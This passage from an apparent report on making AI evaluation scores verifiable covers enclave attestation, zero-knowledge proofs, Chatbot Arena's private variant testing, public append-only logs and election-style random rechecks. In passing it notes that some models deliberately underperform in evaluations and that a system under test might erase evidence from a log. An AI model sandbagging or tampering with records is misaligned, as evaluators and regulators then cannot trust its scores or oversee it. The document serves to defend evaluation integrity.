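The stakes were also low because the pilot tested an older model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated July 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that a successor existed by March 2026, well before the pilot. The older model was small enough to run on a single GPU. Trask and colleagues say larger models will need clusters of sealed machines with encrypted connections between them, which they have not yet built. They found that the hardware's speed was no longer the main obstacle and that legal agreements and code review took more effort.

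### When the tested company owns the cloud

Enclaves were designed to protect a customer from a dishonest cloud operator. Trask and colleagues say this protection fails only if the operator and the chip's manufacturer collude. In the pilot, the cloud operator was Google, the company under test, which had the most to gain from seeing the prompts.

| Part of the pilot | Who supplied or ran it | What an outsider could check |
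|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU | Intel and Nvidia | Signatures from genuine chips, but not the closed code at the lowest level |
| Cloud machines | Google | Little, but the chips encrypt the memory |
| Operating system | Google | Public source, but no way to rebuild an identical copy |
| Software that runs Gemini | Google | Only part of it |
| Software that coordinates the two sides | OpenMined | Public source |
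| Signing and verifying the attestation | Google | Nothing without relying on Google's service |

The last row matters most for trust. The chip's signature can be traced to the manufacturer, but the pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. A reader who doubts Google would therefore have to trust it to confirm that its own machine ran the right software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this reliance increases the trust placed in Google, and they plan to revisit it.

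The coordinating software is more independent, but not fully. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding of the software, the technical report's first author lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations, and half of the report's thirty authors list Google. These ties are less worrying because the source code is public and anyone can inspect it.

Google could remove much of the doubt by running the next test on another company's cloud and letting the evaluator use its own software to verify the chip makers' signatures. Google would then have to load its weights onto a competitor's machines, which is a lot to ask, but it asked AVERI for the same kind of trust. If the hardware can keep an evaluator's prompts from Google, it should also keep Google's weights from Amazon or Microsoft.

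Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several kinds of enclave, so that readers can rely on whichever manufacturer they trust. In their own prototype, Amazon was both the cloud operator and the hardware vendor. Using several kinds makes the score harder to fake, but one broken enclave is then enough to leak the weights or the questions. An evaluator whose main problem is credibility might accept that risk, but a company with valuable weights probably wouldn't.

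### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in hardware. The company runs the model on its own machines and produces a file that anyone can use to verify a statement such as "I know weights W that match the published commitment c, and the model with those weights scores s on test T." The proof reveals nothing else about W. Faking one would require breaking the underlying cryptography.

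South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave an early demonstration on many kinds of model. Their software translates the model into a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications. It then generates a proving key for the company to use and a small verification key for it to publish. The company runs the model on each test item and proves that the answer follows from the circuit and the hidden weights. It then either bundles these proofs or makes one further proof that they are all valid and that the score is correct. The further proof hides the individual answers, which a competitor might otherwise use to train a copy of the model.

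Proving was slow, even though checking was quick:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one result | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network for reading digits | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Older type of language model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Image generator (half of it) | 1.1 million | 2 minutes 22 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Small GPT-style model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |

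The GPT-style model took far longer to prove than the image generator, despite having fewer parameters, because proving time depends on the number of operations. Its proving key also took up 219 gigabytes. Each result is one token, so proving 200 multiple-choice answers would have taken more than six days on one machine, and this model is far too small to be of interest. South and colleagues proposed that a company answer users immediately and prove the answers later, or only when someone challenges one. A user who suspected that the company had substituted another model could then demand proof that the reply came from the committed weights.

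These figures are now out of date. Later in 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that zkLLM, a system designed for language models, could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At that rate, 200 short answers would take about two days. Progress on training has been similar. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) cite a 2025 system that proves one training step of a 10-million-parameter model in less than a second, but they consider such methods usually still too slow to be practical because training takes a huge number of steps. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed work up to August 2025 and listed the high cost of proving among the field's main bottlenecks. They rate the overhead of enclaves as low and of zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high, but consider the proofs a much stronger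 form of verification.

For the group of six, an enclave is the realistic choice for a large model. A proof makes more sense when the model is small, such as one a bank uses to score loan applications, or when nobody will accept the available hardware.

### Certified at 99 per cent, accurate below 30

A valid proof can certify a misleading score. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest company could obtain a cryptographic certificate of more than 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data for a model that scored below 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. Random guessing would do better on yes-or-no predictions, like most of those in the experiments. The cryptography worked as designed, but it certified only the score on the audit data, which the company had seen before committing to its model.

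One example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. It could pass an accuracy audit and then use the certified model to deny claims it should have paid. A commitment that stops the insurer from switching models afterwards would not help customers, because the certified model is the one that wrongly denies their claims. Common statistical tests for whether the training data and the audit data came from the same source did not reliably expose the deception either.

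Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They rate three as plainly vulnerable. The other three are conditional cases because their descriptions mention public datasets, which a company could obtain in advance, but don't specify when the company sees the audit data. The main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the tests on neural networks were only preliminary. The gap between 99 and 30 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how large a gap a company could produce with a large language model. The underlying weakness doesn't depend on the type of model, though, and the leaked questions discussed in earlier sections are a milder form of it.

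The remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of it. Luck and colleagues set out a protocol in three steps: the company commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test items at random, and the company proves its score on those items. Because the company has already fixed the model, it can't adapt it to the questions. They also prove how much the result guarantees. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and passes any model whose measured error is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for bad luck. The chance of passing a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ is then at most

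2e<sup>−2nδ²</sup>,

where n is the number of test items. With 10,000 items and a margin of two percentage points, this is less than one in a thousand.

The group's 200 questions guarantee much less. If it passes models that score at least 80 per cent and wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a bad one, the formula only rules out models with a true accuracy below about 70 per cent. (The formula is cautious. An exact calculation gives just under 75, as in the earlier example of a lucky pass.)

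The group should publish the root of its hash tree before the company commits to a model, so that the group can't tailor the test to the model. The model should receive the sealed questions only after the company has committed to it. In Luck and colleagues' protocol, the company receives the test items in order to prove its score, so the auditor can't safely use them again. An enclave keeps the items hidden from the company, so the group could reuse its 150 questions the following year.

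All of this assumes that the auditor is honest. Luck and colleagues explicitly assume an auditor who may be curious about the company's secrets but follows the rules. Readers of a report by a lab-affiliated evaluator may doubt that the evaluator did so. If someone at the evaluator had emailed the questions to the company a month before the company committed to its model, every hash would still match and every proof would still verify. An outsider could reduce this risk by writing some of the questions after the company has committed, so that the evaluator could not have leaked them beforehand.

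### Proving what a model was trained on

Showing that the test questions were never in the training data would be better still. Liu and Sharma have built a system that records a training run as it happens. A model learns in many small updates, each based on a batch of data. For every update, the system records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, then adds the entry to a signed chain. It also replays a random selection of updates, 1 per cent in the experiments, to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. Someone with the test questions can later search the record for them.

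Liu and Sharma tried this on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the method made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. It almost always detected undeclared data in amounts that earlier research suggests are enough to corrupt a model. They also tried to alter a finished model without disturbing its fingerprint, but could not meaningfully change its behaviour without being detected.

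In the practical version, the software that signs the record runs on a machine the trainer fully controls. Liu and Sharma scramble that software to make it hard to understand, and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or extract its keys. Their mathematical guarantees rely on a stronger arrangement based on zero-knowledge proofs, but the practical version uses scrambled software to keep the system fast. A rich company with a strong motive might get past the scrambling.

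A verifier must also have the model's starting state and final weights, which the group of six is unlikely to have. The method therefore suits models with public weights and doesn't cover models available only through an online interface. The company must start recording before training begins, because nobody can add a record afterward. A search for a question's exact text would also miss translations and close paraphrases, from which a model could learn the answer just as well.

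### What an attested score leaves open

Even if the company commits to its model, the enclave runs it on the sealed questions, and anyone can verify that it scored 85 per cent, the questions may be too easy or the marking program may give credit for wrong answers. An enclave doesn't check whether the test is any good. South and colleagues concede the same about proofs, writing that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If Epoch had run the faulty first version of FrontierMath in an enclave, the scores would have been signed and verifiable despite the test's faults.

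If evaluators made only a weak effort to elicit dangerous skills, their result would also pass verification, and the signature would confirm the low score and the exact prompt that produced it. This helps somewhat, but only if the group publishes the prompt as well as its hash, so that outsiders can read the prompt and object to it.

Proving how a model will behave in use is harder still. Identical weights can behave differently when a customer adds instructions, connects the model to a company's files or talks to it for three hours, and a test of 200 short questions covers none of this. Some models can also deliberately underperform in evaluations, which Schnabl and colleagues list among the ways an audit can go wrong. An enclave would accurately record the resulting score. Serving customers from an enclave with the same hash would show that they have the tested model, but finding out whether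 it behaves the same way with them requires monitoring it in use.

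## Recording every run in a public log

Attestation doesn't stop a group from publishing only its best run. To expose such selective reporting, outsiders need a record of the unpublished runs.

### How much the best of many overstates

Suppose a company has several variants of a model, all equally good, and an evaluator scores each with a standard error of 2 points. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and a 400-question test has one of 2 points when the true score is 80 per cent. Some variants will be luckier than others, and the one with the top score has probably been very lucky. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the top score will exceed the true one by an average of

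s × m<sub>N</sub>,

where s is the standard error and m<sub>N</sub> is the average maximum of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Variants tested | m<sub>N</sub> | Average overstatement when s is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

The first few extra tries cause most of the inflation in the best score. Going from one variant to ten adds 3 points, while going from ten to a hundred adds 2 more. On the six-person group's test of 200 questions, the standard error would be 2.8 points, so the best score of ten would be about 4.4 points too high. A reader who knew about all ten runs could use their average instead.

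Commitments don't help if the group can make as many as it likes. Suppose it wants to show that it can predict which of the next ten models will pass its test. It could write down all 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible sequences of passes and failures, seal each with its own nonce and have them timestamped. Once the results are known, it opens the correct forecast and doesn't mention the other 1,023. A reader who sees only that forecast will think the chance of guessing it was one in 1,024, when the group was certain to have a correct forecast. Counting published hashes wouldn't expose the trick, because the group could put all 1,024 forecasts in one hash tree and publish only the root.

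### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over selective reporting in AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a ranking that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 10 points should beat it in about 51 per cent of their contests, and one that leads by 50 points should win about 57 per cent.

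*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies could test many unreleased variants under codenames and publish only their preferred variant's score. The study drew on about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The operators remove private tests from the data they release, so the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. A separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta.

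These counts are estimates. A model's output can name the wrong maker, and some of the operators' experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, though the researchers recognised those by their names. The researchers may also have missed variants that rarely appeared. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked for Cohere, a company that had submitted its own models to the leaderboard, and the paper discloses those submissions.

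In an experiment on the site, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The operators, by then called LMArena, replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise. They were right, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But the noise also supports the researchers' argument, because a company that can discard one of two scores can keep whichever was higher by chance.

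### How large was the advantage?

The paper's summary box reports a simulated gain of about 100 points with ten variants, while the main text and an appendix report about 50 points with 20 variants. Both figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this objection and estimates the effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

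The two sides give similar estimates of how much luck alone can raise a score. Singh and colleagues calculate a standard error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and their formula gives an overstatement of 17.7 points for the best of 50 identical variants. The formula is an approximation that overestimates the effect when there are few variants. The exact average maximum of 50 draws is 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points.

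They disagree more about variants that really differ. In the appendix's example, 50 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points. By the exact calculation, the variant with the best score would appear about 47 points above the average one. About 43 of those points would be a real advantage with Arena's voters, and about 4 would be luck. The paper counts the whole gain as bias, while LMArena counts it as finding a better model and, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, called it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies satisfy millions of people.

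LMArena's argument is more convincing for a customer who wants to know which model voters prefer, because the winning model really is more popular, though a rival that submitted only one variant may reasonably feel cheated. LMArena denied that it favoured large companies, saying that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January. It also promised to state explicitly that all providers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private tests from academic labs.

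LMArena's defence works only if the company releases the variant that did well, and Meta did not do this with Llama 4. Meta's leaderboard score came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the version the public could download to its platform.

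Private testing can also reveal Arena's prompts to the company being tested. A company that serves a variant through its own online interface receives the prompts Arena's visitors type, so it collects more prompts by testing more variants. In Singh and colleagues' training experiment, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent as the share of Arena data in its final training rose from zero to 70 per cent. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU barely changed. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

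### Arena's rules and owners in 2026

The researchers recommended that the operators publish every variant's score permanently, limit the number of private variants and list every model they remove. They had found that 205 of the 243 public models hardly appeared in contests any more, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. The platform, now called simply Arena, has accepted some of this. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, compare with the recommendations as follows:

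| Recommendation | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish all scores, with no withdrawals | Applies to public models once testing begins. For unreleased models, Arena gives the results privately to the company, which can also withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only what Arena's systems can handle |
| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

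A limit of three variants at a time wouldn't achieve much, because a company could test 27 variants in nine batches before a launch. The limit would need to cover the whole period before each launch, as Singh and colleagues propose elsewhere in the paper.

A newer Arena rule requires a company that wants a leaderboard score shortly before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Under another newer rule, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in after its release.

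New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because a variant that was lucky in the private test is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. A score based only on new votes would remove the overstatement, while pooling 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones would leave about half of it. Before the new votes come in, the overstatement can be large. Arena may treat a rating as stable after as few as 1,000 votes, when the standard error is 11 points by the paper's formula. The best of 27 equally good variants would then look about 22 points better than it was.

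Arena began as a university project, became a company in April 2025 and started selling evaluations that September to customers including AI labs. Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), though customers pay by usage rather than by subscription. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) names the venture firm Felicis and UC Investments as leaders of a January funding round that valued Arena at $1.7 billion. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led another round in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Because Arena earns money from labs it ranks, it is a lab-affiliated evaluator, even if its staff are honest.

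Arena already publishes much that outsiders can check, including its ranking software and some of its data. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models and changes of method by date. On 12 October 2026, for example, it recorded that a new way of scoring command-line errors had shifted many models. But the entries from late April to October 2026 don't mention any withdrawn private tests. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported a total of more than 300 pre-release tests but didn't break them down by company. The changelog is also an ordinary web page, so Arena could edit an old entry without most readers noticing.

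### Inclusion, consistency and split views

An append-only log makes such edits detectable. The chain of hashes described earlier becomes slow to check as it grows, so large logs use a hash tree like the one for sealed test questions, except that new entries are added over time. The operator regularly signs the tree's current root together with the number of entries.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. It works the same way as opening one question from a sealed test, and it takes about 20 hashes in a log of a million entries.

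A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log has four entries, and a reader has saved its root, R<sub>4</sub>. The operator then adds entries five and six, whose hashes are E and F. The new root is

R<sub>6</sub> = H(R<sub>4</sub> ‖ Z), where Z = H(E ‖ F).

The operator gives the reader Z, and the reader hashes it with the saved R<sub>4</sub> and compares the result with R<sub>6</sub>. If the operator had changed or deleted any of the first four entries, the new tree would no longer contain R<sub>4</sub>, and the operator couldn't find a Z that produced R<sub>6</sub> when hashed with R<sub>4</sub>. For other sizes the proof needs a few more hashes but works the same way.

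Neither proof prevents a *split view*, in which the operator shows different people different versions of the log. Customers might see a version without run 19 while the company sees one with it, and both versions would pass every check that either side could make alone. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove the fraud, but somebody has to compare them. One solution is to appoint witnesses, outside organisations that sign a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed. If readers require signatures from four out of five witnesses, an operator with two versions would need at least three witnesses to sign both.

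The proofs also can't show whether an entry belongs in the log. People called monitors have to read the entries and report any that don't.

### Why Certificate Transparency succeeded

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed for websites and published in 2013, uses all of this except a formal system of witnesses. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the site's cryptographic key belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, and most of these can vouch for any site. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued certificates for Google's sites, among others, and somebody used them to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

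Certificate authorities now submit a certificate to several public logs before issuing it. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within a day. The authority delivers these timestamps with the certificate, and the browser checks them on every connection. Monitors read the logs and tell site owners about certificates in their names.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs that an authority owned by the security firm Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Symantec first admitted to issuing 23 improper test certificates. Google's staff found several more in the logs within minutes. Symantec then looked again and reported another 164, as well as 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

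The logs became nearly complete because browsers began to require logging. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without timestamps from at least two logs. Apple followed later that year and Firefox in 2025. An authority can't sell a certificate that triggers browser warnings, so it has a strong commercial reason to log every one. Medical journals had earlier applied similar pressure by refusing to publish unregistered trials.

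No browser automatically checks AI evaluation results, but customers, journals and regulators could refuse to consider unlogged ones. This would still catch less than certificate logging does for websites. A forged certificate is useful only if somebody presents it to a browser, which then looks for its timestamps, whereas nobody has to present an unfavourable test run. Site owners also know which certificates they ordered, so they can recognise one they didn't, but readers of an evaluation have no list of the runs that took place.

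### What the group would log

Readers should therefore accept a result only if the group logged the run before it started, when nobody knew the score. The group of six would make an opening entry with its own name, the company's name, the run's number and a deadline, along with sealed commitments to the plan, the model and the questions. Afterwards it would add a closing entry with the score, or with the reason the run had failed. Part of its log might look like this:

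| Run | Opened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 March | 79% |
| 18 | 3 March | 81% |
| 19 | 4 March | None by the deadline |
| 20 | 5 March | 85% |

If the group reported only the 85 per cent score, a reader could check the log, see that the three known scores averaged about 82, and ask what had happened to run 19. The reader should count that run as a failure unless the group had a good answer. Even if a contract forbade the group to publish the result, the log would still show that it was missing.

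The names have to be public, because a monitor can't search for a company's runs if every field is a hash. The group could also divide its runs between two identities, so the log's operator should check who is making the entries. Trial runs are harder to deal with, because engineers often send a few questions just to test the connection, and logging each attempt would make the important entries hard to find. A workable rule is to log a run as soon as it uses one of the sealed questions.

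Companies may object that the log would reveal unreleased products, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private tests, including anonymity before a release. But an entry such as "a model from Meta", with the details sealed until launch, reveals fairly little, and on Chatbot Arena anyone could often learn as much by asking the model. When a company released one variant, it would have to open the entries for all the others it had tested for that launch.

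Much of the software already exists, including Rekor, the public log that can hold PRML plans. The installation files for *falsify-inspect* have Rekor entries numbered around 1.55 billion. An inclusion proof in a single tree of that size would take 31 hashes. But no person could read through that many entries, so AI evaluations would need either a separate log or monitors with good search software.

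Neither the evaluator nor the company should run the log. The log must also be on machines that the system under test can't reach, so that the system can't erase evidence of what it did.

### Making sure every run is in the log

A log proves what the group entered, but not that it entered everything. Evaluators could try to close this gap in several ways.

Numbering the runs takes the least effort. If a group's entries skip from 18 to 20, readers will ask about 19. The gap exposes a run that the group numbered and then tried to drop, but the group can still do a run without numbering it.

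*Registration before access* prevents that as long as the company cooperates. The company would issue a temporary key to the model only after receiving the group's inclusion proof for the opening entry, and the key would expire when the run was due to end. This works best for unreleased models, which the group can't access otherwise. If the model is already on sale, a member of the group can open an ordinary account, and if the weights are public, the group can run the model on its own computers.

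*Signed usage counts* allow a check afterwards. The company would sign a statement of how many requests the group's accounts had made between two dates and how much text they had sent and received. One run of 200 questions should take about 200 requests. If the company counted 4,000 requests and the log showed only one run, the group would have to explain about nineteen runs' worth of extra use. The amount of text matters too, because the group could put several questions in one request. Like a temporary key, the count misses any account the company doesn't know belongs to the group.

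*Readers who refuse unlogged results* give the group a reason to use the log. But the group could still test 27 variants secretly, pick the best and log a single official run of it. If that run used the same questions and the model gave the same answers, the lucky score would come up again. Fresh questions would remove the luck, for the same reason that fresh votes do on Arena.

The same is true when a company tests its variants in-house and sends only the favourite to the evaluator. The evaluator's log can't include those tests, but the favourite will do well on fresh questions only if it is better at that kind of question.

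Most of these methods fail if the company and the group collude. The company can give the group access without a log entry, or sign a false count. To prevent this, each official run must require something that neither of them controls. For example, an outsider could write new questions for each run and release one set for each opening entry in the log. The outsider would send the questions encrypted to sealed hardware, which would put them to the model once and then delete them.

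| Method | If only the evaluator cheats | If the company helps |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered runs | Exposes deleted runs, but not unnumbered ones | No better |
| Registration before access | Works if the company controls all access | Fails |
| Signed usage counts | Works if the count covers every account | Fails |
| Readers refuse unlogged results | Exposes only the runs that the group logs | No better |
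| Outsider releases new questions once per entry | Works | Works if the outsider is honest and the hardware holds |

The last method costs the most, because somebody has to pay an outsider to write new questions for every run. It also requires an outsider whom the company can't influence, so the group would rely on that person for some of the institutional independence it lacks. For a routine product comparison, numbered runs and a signed usage count may be enough. When the company and the evaluator would both lose a lot from a bad score, readers have good reason to ask that an outsider write the questions.

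## Rechecking a random sample

A log can show that the group of six made run 20 and reported 85 per cent for it, but not that the model answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Somebody outside the group has to check the answers to establish that. Checking every answer can take a lot of work when marking requires judgement, and publishing them all would make the test unfit for reuse. Checking a random sample takes less work and can be nearly as good.

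### Commit, draw, reveal, recheck

Suppose the group has doubled its test to 400 questions and reports that the model got 340 right. A recheck has four steps:

1. After the run, the group makes one file for each question, containing the question, the model's complete answer, any use of tools, the mark, the reason for the mark and a nonce. It hashes the files, combines the hashes in a tree like the one for its sealed questions, and has the root timestamped. It also publishes a plain list of the 400 marks.
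2. A random number that nobody could have known at the time of the commitment picks 60 of the files.
3. The group gives those files to a rechecker, who hashes them to confirm that they are the ones it committed to.
4. The rechecker marks the recorded answers afresh, ideally before looking at the group's marks, or puts the questions to the model again.

The list of marks lets anyone count the right answers. Without it, the group could mark 320 answers right, pass every check of an individual file, and still report 340. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, likewise ask that when officials audit ballots one by one, the public get proof that the individual records add up to the reported result.

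The group must not choose the sample. If it has altered 20 marks, it still has 380 unaltered files and could hand over any 60 of them. It must not know the sample in advance either, because it could then alter only the other files. Appel and Stark apply this rule to polling districts, arguing that nobody should be able to tell whether auditors will check a district until officials have published its count.

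Some random checks work without a commitment. *Commit-Reveal Use Cases* gives the example of a blood sample, which clearly comes from the athlete being tested. But a transcript is a file, and the group could quickly rewrite it after learning that the rechecker wanted it.

### Where the random number comes from

Election officials in Colorado, California and Rhode Island have rolled dice at public ceremonies and fed the result into a program that picks the ballots to recheck. Dice work well for people who can watch them, but readers elsewhere may prefer a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. A network of companies and universities called the League of Entropy runs one such beacon, drand. The network had 23 computers when it launched a faster version of the beacon (drand, 2023). The operators jointly sign the number of each round, and the hash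 of their signature is the random value. Anyone can verify the signature, but no operator can produce it alone. Cloudflare, one of the operators, argues for spreading the work this way because a corrupt insider once profited from a beacon with a single source.

In the draft *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, a server registers the list of hashes, waits up to three seconds for the next value from the drand beacon, and uses that value to shuffle the list. The items at the top are the sample, and anyone can repeat the shuffle to confirm it.

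The speed would let the group keep committing until a draw missed every altered file. If 20 of 400 files were altered, about one in 28 random draws of 60 files would miss them all, so the group would need about a minute and a half. Under the draft, servers report how many commitments a signing key has made in the past hour and month, but the group could create a new key for each attempt. The plan could better prevent this by naming the draw in advance, such as the first drand value after noon on the day after the run's deadline. Readers would then accept only one commitment per run, the one in the public log.

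The draft also overstates the beacon's protection when it puts the limit on backdating at about three seconds. Old drand values stay public, so a server that was helping the group could sign a receipt today and put last Tuesday's value on it. A beacon value shows that a receipt was signed after the value was published, but not how long after. The group therefore also needs a timestamp from a service that neither it nor the company controls.

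### What 60 rechecks can find

If a test has N items, of which K are altered, and the rechecker examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered item is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only honest items.

Suppose the model really got 320 of the 400 questions right, and the group changed 20 marks to reach 340. A recheck of 60 files would find at least one of the 20 about 96 per cent of the time. If the group had changed only four marks, the recheck would find one about 48 per cent of the time. The smaller case is easy to work out by hand. The first altered file escapes the draw with a chance of 340/400, the second with 339/399, and so on:

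(340/400) × (339/399) × (338/398) × (337/397) ≈ 0.52.

On a 400-question test, changing twenty marks raises the score by five points, from 80 to 85 per cent, while changing four raises it by one point. The standard error at this level is two points, so a reader comparing products can mostly ignore a one-point distortion. The recheck is therefore good at catching fraud large enough to mislead such a reader, and the fraud it tends to miss is too small to do so.

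This breaks down near a pass mark. A model with 318 right answers fails at 80 per cent, and two changed marks are enough to pass it. A recheck of 60 would find one of them only 28 per cent of the time. The size of the sample should therefore depend on how far the reported score is above the pass mark:

| Reported score | Marks that must be wrong if the model really failed | Rechecks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
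|---|---|---|
| 85% | 21 | 52 |
| 83% | 13 | 82 |
| 81% | 5 | 180 |
| 80% | 1 | 380 |

The rechecker can do slightly better by drawing only from the 340 answers that the group marked right, because only wrong answers marked right can inflate the score. That raises the two chances from 96 to 98 per cent and from 48 to 54 per cent. On a test of dangerous skills, where the company wants a low score, the rechecker should draw from the answers marked wrong.

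Even if all 60 rechecked files are in order, the rechecker can only be 95 per cent confident that no more than 18 marks were altered. The true score could still be four points lower than the reported one.

### How election auditors handle the same problem

Election officials have to convince the losing side, which has reason to doubt them, and their profession has thought harder than most about what counts as evidence. In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) were concerned about touchscreen voting machines whose only record of a vote was the one their own software wrote. They proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an unnoticed fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. In the strong form of this property, officials can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election. Hand-marked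 paper ballots counted by scanners have the strong form, because people can count the ballots themselves.

Rivest and Wack noted that the idea could extend to other parts of an election, including the poll workers. It extends just as easily to an AI evaluator. An evaluation would meet the standard if the evaluator could not change the score without being detected, and the strong form if an outsider could work out the right score from the records without using the model again.

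A detectable error may still go unnoticed if nobody looks for it. In 2012 Philip Stark and David Wagner therefore proposed "evidence-based elections". *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) sums up the idea with their equation "Evidence = auditability + auditing". They called for a strongly software-independent voting system, a compliance audit to establish that officials had protected the ballots, and a risk-limiting audit of the count.

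A risk-limiting audit guarantees a minimum chance, such as 95 per cent, of correcting a wrong outcome. Auditors draw ballots at random until they have strong evidence for the reported winner or have counted every ballot by hand. As in the table above, how many they must check depends on the margin. In California's 2018 primary for governor, voters cast about seven million ballots, and the candidate who took the second spot in the final round led the third-place candidate by 8.8 per cent of the ballots. Appel and Stark calculate that checking about 80 ballots from the whole state would have been enough to confirm this result, if the auditors found no errors. Sampling saves proportionally less work on a 400-question test, where 52 rechecks already cover about an eighth of the questions.

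Compliance audits exist because even a careful count of inaccurate records can give the wrong result. Many US voters use ballot-marking devices, touchscreens that print the voter's choices on paper. In an experiment that Appel and Stark describe, the machines misprinted one vote on every ballot, and only 7 per cent of voters noticed. At that rate, if hackers made the machines switch 5 per cent of the votes, about one voter in 285 would complain, and few officials would annul an election over that. A full hand count of the printed ballots would then confirm the wrong winner. Appel and Stark call an audit of untrustworthy paper "security theater".

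The group's transcripts resemble those printed ballots. If the group's program replaces 20 wrong answers with right ones before it writes the files, a rechecker who re-marks all 400 answers will still get 85 per cent. The record has to be trustworthy from the moment the model answers. The company could sign each answer before sending it, sealed hardware could produce the files, or an outsider could run the test, as First Proof's organisers did.

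A compliance audit of the run would then check whether files could have been left out or changed. Election auditors compare the number of ballots that officials sent out with the number that came back used, spoiled or blank, and they do their own count of the paper ballots instead of relying on the voting system's figures. A rechecker could compare the 400 files with the questions the group sealed beforehand and with the number of requests the company recorded. They could also check who was able to edit the files between the run and the commitment. As with the log, the company's signatures and counts don't help if the company is colluding with the group.

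### Answers that vary and markers who disagree

A rerun can catch replaced answers, which a second marking can't, but models often give different answers to the same question. If a model gets a question right half the time, it will fail half of all reruns after a genuine success. The rechecker could ask each sampled question ten times. This model would then fail all ten only about once in a thousand times. But a model that gets the question right only 5 per cent of the time would fail all ten about 60 per cent of the time, even after a genuine success. Consistent failure on one question is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove tampering by itself.

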